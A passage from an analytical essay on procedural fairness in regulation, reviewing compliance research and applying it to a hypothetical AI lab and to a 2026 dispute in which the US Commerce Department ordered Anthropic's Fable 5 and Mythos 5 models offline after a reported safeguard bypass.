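| Control | The firm can put its case and have it count | The official meets Larkfield after making a final decision |
| Impartiality | The authority is not biased | It suspends Heron because Larkfield's founder criticized the president |
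| Ethicality | It respects the firm's rights | Inspectors copy employees' private messages without a warrant |

Process control is the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker and have it taken into account, while decision control is a say over the result. A company has little of either if it doesn't know what it is accused of. Not knowing was a large part of Anthropic's complaint about the June letter.

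None of the six facets concerns whether an agency has the legal power to give an order or whether the order requires something wrong. The police could satisfy all of them and still order Larkfield to identify peaceful demonstrators.

### Australian nursing homes

Makkai and Braithwaite were the first to test the theory quantitatively on organizations. In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. They then met the staff, who could dispute the ratings, and discussed with them how to fix any problems. The home had six weeks to object to the final report.

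Inspectors visited 410 homes in the first round and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. After the second visit, Makkai and Braithwaite sent questionnaires to the directors who had been in charge throughout, asking how fairly the inspectors had treated them. They tested whether the directors' ratings of fairness predicted how many standards a home met on the second visit, after adjusting for its score on the first. The main analysis covered 192 homes.

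| Possible influence | Extra standards met per point on its scale | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Inspectors' use of praise | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Directors' fear of detection and punishment | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The measure of overall fairness combined every facet except accuracy, which was only weakly related to the others. The effect of overall fairness was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that fairness has no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.54 standards per point on a scale from 0 to 10, so a home that moved from the least fair treatment to the fairest could have met about two fewer standards or about five more. Praise had a clearer effect, with homes meeting about one and a half more standards when their inspectors' use of praise was one standard deviation higher.

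When Makkai and Braithwaite tested the facets separately, only control was significantly linked to improved compliance. Homes tended to improve more when their directors felt they had some influence over the inspection. Makkai and Braithwaite had expected control to matter most after watching 58 inspection events, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance, even though they tested several facets.

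A bigger problem is that the directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, and one of the questions was whether their comments two years earlier had influenced the ratings. A director whose home had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners than they were. Directors who argued well may also have talked the inspectors into higher ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite reply that independent inspectors rating the same homes agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96. That is reassuring about the inspectors' own judgment, but less so about what they conceded in meetings with staff. Makkai and Braithwaite call for experiments to settle which way the influence runs.

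Directors' satisfaction with the inspection program was much more closely related to how fairly inspectors treated them than to the scores their homes received. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with overall fairness, but only 0.01 with a home's score at the first inspection and 0.15 at the second. But a firm can be happy with its regulator without complying any better, so an AI company's praise for an agency is weak evidence that the oversight is working.

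Hardly any directors appealed, and almost half had no opinion on how easy it was to get a complaint heard. American homes rarely appealed a ban on new admissions, which ended as soon as the home fixed the problem. A New Jersey inspector told the researchers that "because they control their destiny, they don't challenge it". An order that states exactly what would end it gives a firm a kind of control even if nobody consulted the firm beforehand. Feeling heard can also keep a dispute out of court. Makkai and Braithwaite cite a 1993 American study by Allan Lind and colleagues, in which companies' representatives were more willing to accept an arbitrator's award instead of going to trial if they thought the arbitration had been fair.

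On average, the homes' directors agreed with the inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and 42% of them agreed on all 31. The study therefore provides little evidence about firms that think their regulator is wrong, such as a lab disputing an order.

### Managers who ignore an order

A survey of American environmental managers comes closer to the case of a disputed order. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked people whether they would ignore an environmental agency's order to comply with the law. Respondents read short invented stories whose details the researchers varied at random, a method called a factorial survey. The researchers wrote to several thousand people with environmental responsibilities at organizations across the United States. About 12% of those the letters could reach,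 or 717 people, logged in.

Most respondents read two stories in which a manager breaks the law and one in which a manager does more than the law requires. They then estimated the chance they would do the same. The offenses were ignoring the agency's order, ignoring the rules on labeling hazardous waste, and releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at three times the permitted level. The managers who did more than the law required either kept emissions 40% below the limit or tightened security around toxic chemicals to guard against terrorism. The researchers analyzed 1,465 answers.

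Respondents who believed that people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right were much less likely to say they would ignore the agency's order (a standardized coefficient of −1.18). This belief had no significant effect on whether they would release the toxin or mislabel the waste. Respondents who thought the government should leave blameless people alone, a measure of impartiality used by Rorie and colleagues, were also less likely to ignore the order (−0.79). Those who thought regulators should let people defend themselves were slightly more likely to tighten security (0.10) but no more likely to cut emissions.

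Of the five acts, only ignoring an order and tightening security involve direct contact with a government agency. Rorie and colleagues concluded that fairness and legitimacy influence managers only when they deal with regulators directly. This makes sense, since managers can hardly feel unfairly treated by an agency they never meet. If the finding is right, it matters for AI, where a few labs deal with officials constantly.

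But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers drew the distinction between direct and indirect dealings after seeing the results. They tested 38 links between a belief about fairness or legitimacy and one of the five acts. Four were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about two. The two strongest results, both for ignoring the order, are unlikely to be due to chance, but they concern a general duty to obey the law rather than fair treatment. Respondents were also more likely to ignore the order when the story mentioned that the company had fired somebody for similar behavior. Rorie and colleagues suggest that this may be defiance of harsh rules, but they warn that the analyses of single offenses had few responses for the number of variables.

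The survey measured what managers value, such as regulators who listen, not how any regulator had treated them. It suggests that managers' beliefs about obeying laws they disagree with affect what they would do with an order. But respondents were also more likely to ignore the order if a supervisor in the story had asked them to. Engineers at a lab may likewise ignore an order from a regulator they respect if the chief executive tells them to carry on.

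### Doubt, defiance and empty compliance

People may object to the law behind an order as well as to the official who sent it. In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009) used surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement to compare people who doubted the laws with people who accepted them. Fair treatment affected compliance more among people who doubted the laws. One would expect this, because people who accept a law have a reason to obey it even when an official treats them badly. A government that uses export controls to deal with AI safety therefore needs fair procedures more than one enforcing a statute that the industry accepts.

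Threats may be especially risky with such people. *Regulating more effectively* (Murphy, 2005) followed Australian taxpayers who had joined aggressive schemes to reduce their tax. The legality of these schemes was often unclear, much as an AI company and an agency may sincerely disagree about what a new rule covers. Murphy found that trying to coerce and threaten these taxpayers could make them see the tax office as less legitimate, which in turn affected whether they later complied. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991), an earlier analysis of the same nursing home inspections, found some evidence that directors complied more if they expected inspectors to detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered.

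The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite developed a way to describe how firms and people regard an authority, partly through the nursing home research. She called these stances motivational postures, and Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, list five. Larkfield could take any of them towards its regulator:

- Commitment: Larkfield shares the agency's goals and wants oversight to succeed.
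- Capitulation: it accepts that the agency is in charge and does as it is told, whatever it thinks of the goals.
- Resistance: it thinks the agency is unfair or hostile and pushes back.
- Disengagement: it no longer cares what the agency thinks.
- Game-playing: it treats the rules as something for its lawyers to work around.

A posture is an attitude, so it doesn't determine what a firm will do. Larkfield could resist and still obey every order, and it could be committed to oversight in general while resisting one official. A company that complies under protest may well be doing both. Resistance may be less troublesome for the agency than it looks, because a firm that complains about unfairness still wants the agency to treat it better. A disengaged firm doesn't, and a game-playing firm may never complain at all.

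*Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (Murphy, 2016) tested whether fair treatment could change defiant attitudes, using repeated surveys of tax offenders and surveys of people who had recently dealt with the police. Over time, fair treatment reduced resistance but not dismissiveness, which means no longer caring about the authority. It promoted self-reported compliance about equally well whether or not people were defiant. If the same is true of firms, an agency has a good chance of winning back a lab that protests loudly. A lab that considers the agency irrelevant might also obey a fair order, but its attitude probably wouldn't improve.

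Counting how often firms obey can also mislead, because a firm may do what an order requires and still defeat its purpose. Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, in which people accept the official means to a goal but lose all interest in the goal itself. At one American nursing home, inspectors had earlier required staff to write goals into each resident's care plan. The staff chose goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". For a resident whose problem was "upset and demanding behavior", the goal was to control it twice a day. The home had written its goals, but the care was appalling. The researchers saw a rat in the home, and staff had been giving residents their evening sleeping pills at eight in the morning.

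Suppose an agency orders Larkfield to test whether each new version of Heron helps with biological weapons. Larkfield runs the same easy test every time, passes, and files a report that nobody reads. It has fully obeyed the order without making anyone safer. This ritualism is easy to confuse with silent compliance, and it is arguably worse than an open objection, from which the agency at least learns that something is wrong. The lab may not intend it. Its compliance staff may slowly come to see filing the report as their job, particularly if the agency only ever asks whether they have filed it.

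A firm that resents a penalty can do harm even if it pays. The head of an American nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money from food or medical supplies rather than from profits, and will blame the bureaucrats. An AI company that resented a fine could similarly cut its safety team's budget to protect its profits.

### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

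Most of this research compares people who feel fairly treated with people who don't. But people who already respect the law may both obey it and view officials more favorably. A conscientious nursing home director, for instance, probably gets on well with inspectors and also runs a good home.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this criticism of research on the police in a 2017 essay. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the studies published since and still found no good evidence that fairer policing makes people more law-abiding. They argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community, culture and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. They say this objection goes deeper than a call for randomized experiments. They are especially skeptical that fair treatment would reduce crimes such as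 assault and theft, since nearly everybody already accepts the laws against them. They still think the police should treat people fairly for its own sake.

This argument seems weaker for AI oversight. Few executives grew up with strong feelings about who should approve the release of a language model. A new agency also has no long history with the industry, so most of what a lab knows about it could come from its first few orders.

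Tyler replied to the 2017 essay that experiments and other causal studies from outside policing already justify reform, according to a summary in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017). Evidence from one field can support a theory in another, but the effect may depend on the setting. Patients who accept a considerate doctor's advice want to get well, but an AI company may lose a great deal of money by accepting an agency's decision.

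Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, partly support Tyler's theory. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* combined 64 studies. Across these, people who perceived fair treatment were somewhat more likely to comply. In the studies that followed people over time, perceived fairness predicted belief in legitimacy, and that belief predicted compliance, but fairness had no reliable direct link to compliance. This broadly fits Tyler's theory that fairness increases compliance by strengthening belief in legitimacy. But even studies that follow people over time can't show what would happen if an authority changed how it treated them.

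The review *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* covered programs in which police changed how they treated people, for example by inviting citizens to participate or showing them more respect. The programs improved satisfaction, compliance and cooperation, but they didn't reliably improve legitimacy. So fairer treatment may make people more cooperative for some reason other than legitimacy, which is Tyler's explanation. People may be returning a courtesy, or they may better understand what the officer wants.

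Researchers increasingly use experiments in which people read about an invented encounter with a fair or unfair police officer. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 such studies and looked for confounds, meaning other differences between the stories that could explain the results. If the fair officer also lets a driver off with a warning, readers may be reacting to the warning. Even a well-designed study of this kind measures what people say about an imaginary encounter, which is quite different from what a company does when an order would cost it millions of dollars.

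The best causal evidence on firms comes from Vietnam. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, ran a field experiment in which some firms could comment on draft regulations. Those firms' views of the government's regulatory authority improved more than other firms' did, and they complied better and were more likely to let government-affiliated auditors examine their factories. Another group of firms received information about the draft without a chance to comment. According to J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, their overall compliance did not improve, so the benefit seems to have come from having a say rather than from knowing the rules.

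This experiment largely avoids the nursing home study's problem of cause and effect, and it points to the same facet, control. But Vietnam is a single-party state, where firms may value a rare chance to be heard more than American companies would. The firms were also commenting on a general rule before the government adopted it, whereas an oversight order names one company and may give it only hours to comply. A hearing after the order might have a similar effect, but this experiment can't establish that.

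An agency might also learn to make firms feel they have control without giving them any. *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, an essay on policing, argues that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. The same applies to tactics used on companies. If an agency listens to Larkfield for two hours and ignores everything it says, Larkfield may well feel better about the order but has no more reason to think it is correct.

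### How a firm's conduct changes its regulator

These studies test how a regulator's behavior affects a firm's compliance. A lab deciding how to answer an order also needs to know how its own behavior will affect the regulator. None of the experiments above varied how a firm behaved, and an agency has different incentives from a firm, so the findings don't show that a polite lab will get a more reasonable agency or that a lab that sues will get a vindictive one.

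There is a little evidence about regulators' trust in firms. Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, used the Australian inspections to study how much inspectors trusted the homes. When a home was untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, inspectors treated its managers with more distrust and intervened more. Trust was also associated with improved compliance. This suggests that a reliable firm earns trust and then behaves better because of it, but inspectors may also be good at recognizing homes that would have improved anyway.

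The trust in that study seems to have depended on how well a home was run, not on how its managers objected to a rating. A lab with a good safety record may get a more sympathetic hearing when it disputes an order, though the study didn't test this. The study also doesn't show how much trust a lab would lose by protesting publicly or suing.

Sunkee Lee, an organizational theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, and coauthors found that inspectors can place unwarranted trust in clients who resemble them in important ways, and then inspect those clients less rigorously. The bias had less effect on more professional inspectors, according to the university. AI oversight seems vulnerable to the same bias, because the people who can evaluate an advanced model have often studied or worked with the people who built it. A lab that wants effective oversight should worry if its inspectors are too friendly.

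Firms can also wear a regulator down. The American nursing home with the absurd care plans was inspected after a paramedic complained that two nurses had waited for an ambulance instead of trying to revive a patient, who died. The inspectors thought the home should probably be closed. But a nursing home's lawyer had recently treated them harshly in another case, which left them "washed out", and they didn't want to go through it again. Braithwaite and colleagues describe the inspectors' enforcement as "limp".

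This is only one case, and the lawyer may have done nothing improper. But the threshold for disobedience included damage to oversight as a reason not to break an order, and here a firm damaged oversight by using its legal rights. That harmed the residents of a dangerous home, who had no part in the earlier dispute.

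## Obeying while objecting: the 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's order arrived on June 12, 2026, and published its objections the same day. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. By then Anthropic had also given the government a good deal of what it wanted, so the lifting of the order is not clear evidence that complying under protest worked.

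### From release to restoration

Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. In April the company had given an earlier Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of American companies so they could repair their own systems. Officials later approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organizations, and the company then told them it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

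On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted organizations for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards against use in hacking.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy first mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and was also worried about other labs' models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

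On the morning of June 12, senior White House officials met to discuss the problem. At 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amodei spoke to about half a dozen officials over three calls and argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk they feared. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump personally authorized the restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

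Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government allowed a first group of American users to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

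### Two accounts of one Friday

Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that one official blamed the company's "recklessness" and that a source said it had dismissed the government's first concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarizes a post in which Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave a similar account. People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

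| Subject | Officials' account | Account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June 2 executive order | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| What the bypass did | It opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It turned up minor flaws that weaker public models could also find |
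| The request to act | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Officials gave no details, and the company never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The order | It was a last resort after hours of pleading | It followed a sudden demand with a 90-minute deadline |

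In their accounts of the request to act, the two sides may be describing the same conversation. Someone who asks for more time when the deadline is 90 minutes away has not refused, but an official could fairly take it as a refusal because the deadline will still pass.

The officials' main grievance is about what Anthropic did before the order. Until the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., they were making a request, however forcefully, and the company could lawfully decline it, as it did at lunchtime. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic obeyed under protest. The refusal seems to have angered the government more than the protest did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

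Anthropic's complaint about the letter needs some qualification. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. But Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. So the government gave a reason but no evidence for it, and the reason wasn't the one Anthropic had spent the afternoon arguing about. Over the weekend, Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a third possible reason, suspected Chinese access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised that with the company. If so, Anthropic had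 no chance to rebut the suspicion or fix the problem.

The later evidence on the technical dispute mostly favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one case in Amazon's report where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw. All eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which about 80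 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

But the June 12 statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until June 30, by which time it had tests showing that the code was nothing special. The omission may have been innocent, since the company had barely had time to study the report before making its first statement, but officials who already had the report would still have noticed what was missing.

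The tests also leave part of the government's worry unanswered. They show that one bypass, as Amazon used it, gave attackers nothing new. They can't show that nobody would find a better one, and underneath Fable 5's safeguards was a model that Anthropic itself described as better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled humans. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes, put it unkindly: a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it sooner or later. (He has a point, although a company that hid the danger would deserve worse.)

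### The letter and the law behind it

An "is informed" letter is private and takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or comment period. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign national.

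Americans were affected too because the company couldn't separate them from foreign nationals. Opening a Claude account requires an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, and users can easily disguise their location, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as an engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and even perfect location data would not have identified them.

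Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. One concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter also shut out British hospitals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the factual basis of the order and the criteria for ending it.

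The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives only answers while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" only if the company releases the technology or its source code. It adds that Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A chatbot seems much closer to a cloud service than to a transfer of technology.

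The government's best reply is that enough access to a model amounts to a release, because someone can send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing it. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished programs that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

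*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes another legal argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's answer to a question about cyberweapons. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 is harmless. It can justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters don't work, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

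A court might never have settled this, because ordinary judicial review is unavailable in most export-control disputes. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech, or that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. A judge could therefore have considered whether chatting with a model is an export, but would have had far less room to decide whether Amazon's findings justified a recall, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

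One customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, did sue. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may have influenced the firm's criticism of the order.

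### How fair was the procedure?

Makkai and Braithwaite's six facets of fair procedure let us judge the order without first deciding whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The scores below are judgments and cover the period up to the end of June.

| Facet | In the government's favor | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Officials said no other model had reached Mythos's level | Weaker models could do what Amazon's report described, and stayed online | Poor |
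| Accuracy | Officials ran Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency | They acted within about a day and without an interagency review | Mixed |
| Correctability | Lutnick explained how to apply for a license | The application went back to the department that had issued the order | Poor |
| Control | Amodei had three calls before the letter, and his staff had almost daily meetings after it | Before the letter, he was answering evidence he had not been able to study | Poor, then good |
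| Impartiality | A White House official said the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon | Several officials had a history of attacking the company | Doubtful |
| Ethicality | The government took no data and no model weights | The order may have exceeded the law, and it shut out the company's own foreign staff | Unsettled |

The low score for consistency is the most open to argument. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. That rule treats like cases alike if what matters is the power of the underlying model, but if what matters is what the bypass unlocked, Anthropic's competitors should have received letters too. Nobody had announced the rule before enforcing it, however. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that ten days earlier the White House had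 issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Accuracy is also arguable. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers thought highly of the original safeguards. Both could be true, since very strong safeguards may still be too weak for the model they protect, but the researchers' praise is awkward for Kessler.

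Some evidence suggests that officials were not impartial, but it does not prove it. Sacks had earlier called the company "woke". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". An aviation regulator would be unlikely to talk about a grounded aircraft that way. But some of the officials who felt betrayed in June had argued for giving Anthropic another chance after the Pentagon dispute.

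The order also gave Anthropic no clear way to get it lifted. Nursing homes in the American research rarely fought a ban on new admissions because they knew that fixing the problem would end it. Lutnick's license requirement, however, applied "until further notice". Sacks said the ball was in Anthropic's court, which sounds like an invitation to fix the problem, but officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

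### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first concession was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the bypass technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, so the company made its product somewhat worse for honest users to remove a danger it considered minor.

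The other concessions were promises about future conduct:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the government gets expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- The company will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
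- It will set up teams for joint research on government priorities and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared voluntary security standard.

Some of the promises continued cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier, and a company that wants oversight should be happy to keep most of them. They also go well beyond the bypass that started the dispute.

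Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses may be more useful than any of the promises. Each bypass would be rated on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. The bypass Amazon found would probably score low on the first measure, which would favor Anthropic, but a regulator with an agreed scale could at least have said in June which score it disputed.

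### Why the order ended

The protest does not appear to have persuaded the government, since the controls stayed in place as outside support for Anthropic grew. By June 14 the company had published its case, about 80 experts had backed it, and politicians in Britain and France were calling the shutdown a reason to stop depending on American AI. The talks still ended on June 16 without the controls being lifted. The publicity may even have hurt Anthropic. Axios reported that the statement dismissing Amazon's findings added "fuel to the fire", and that the company then enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

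The timing fits concession better. The day after the order, Sacks said the government wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass. Anthropic dealt with it, made its promises, and got the model back. But the government released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, and a better filter on Fable 5 can't explain that. Mythos 5 went to approved American organizations, and officials had been upset for weeks about who had access to it, so control over the list of users may have mattered to them as much as the safeguards did.

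The government also retreated. It had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it settled for a filter that stops one technique almost every time. Anthropic had argued on technical grounds, both publicly and in nearly daily meetings, that perfect safeguards don't exist. Most likely, Anthropic's concession ended the order, and its argument reduced how much it had to concede. It is impossible to tell from one case how much of that argument needed to be public, though the bipartisan questions from the House would have been very unlikely without some publicity.

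Both sides also faced pressures that had little to do with their arguments. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and the government's power to switch off its best product was bad for the share price. For officials, a long ban might have frightened customers away from American AI generally. That damage has partly happened anyway. According to an essay in Lawfare, Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

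Officials may also have learned how well a threat works. Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera in July gives this some support. Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order, which is supposed to be voluntary. Concession may still have worked for Anthropic, and if it did, officials had good reason to draw that conclusion about threats.

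That complicates the earlier calculation about disobedience, which included damage to oversight only when a company breaks an order. Obedience can also damage oversight if officials learn from it that a private letter gets results faster than a rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warned that the order might make labs less open with the government about their models. This doesn't mean that Anthropic should have kept Fable 5 online, but its protest had value apart from persuading Lutnick, because Congress would have had much less reason to ask what the rules were if the company had complied quietly.

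### Should Anthropic have paused sooner, or sued?

Most commentators criticized the government. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Even a supporter of AI oversight, who wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models, objected in Transformer's essay *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

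Some specialists in export law defended the government. Dilyn Loveless, a lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the sort of thing they exist to govern. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the blocking power in Amodei's June essay relied on third-party assessments and covered cybersecurity, and that Amazon was, at a stretch, a third party. The comparison leaves out his demand for protection against arbitrary decisions, but it shows how easily an official could think Anthropic was getting what it had asked for.

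One argument for pausing sooner is that a lab has reasons to distrust its own confidence. On June 12 Anthropic was judging its flagship product three days after launch, with a stock market listing ahead. Taking Fable 5 down for a weekend would have lost the company some revenue and caused some embarrassment, but it could have recovered from both. It could have offered to pause the model for 72 hours in return for the full evidence and a meeting with the government's testers. If officials had then failed to produce the evidence, Anthropic could have restored the model and protested from a much stronger position.

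The argument against a pause is that if Anthropic had given in to a phone call within 90 minutes, without evidence or a legal document, officials would have had no need to send the next company a written order. A fixed time limit on the pause only partly answers this objection. The claim that a pause would have prevented the order also comes from people with an interest in blaming Anthropic. The pause still looks like the better choice, mainly because being wrong about a bypass could have done much more harm than pausing for a weekend.

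Bullock and *Harvard Law Review* had the strongest doubts about the order's legality, but neither urged Anthropic to sue. A lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether access to a model is an export, which would have guided every other lab. Legion dropped its case, so there is still no such ruling, and Commerce can send the same letter again. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, its strongest complaint was the one a judge was least able to hear, and it got its models back in less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first hearing on the merits. Anthropic could also have sued while negotiating, though Forecast International thought Amodei's essay might hamper the company's case.

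### OpenAI in Italy

OpenAI went through a similar sequence three years earlier, which ended in a lawsuit. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, after the press reported that ChatGPT had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, supplied information and offered to cooperate. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a series of measures, including a public information campaign by May 15. ChatGPT returned at the end of April.

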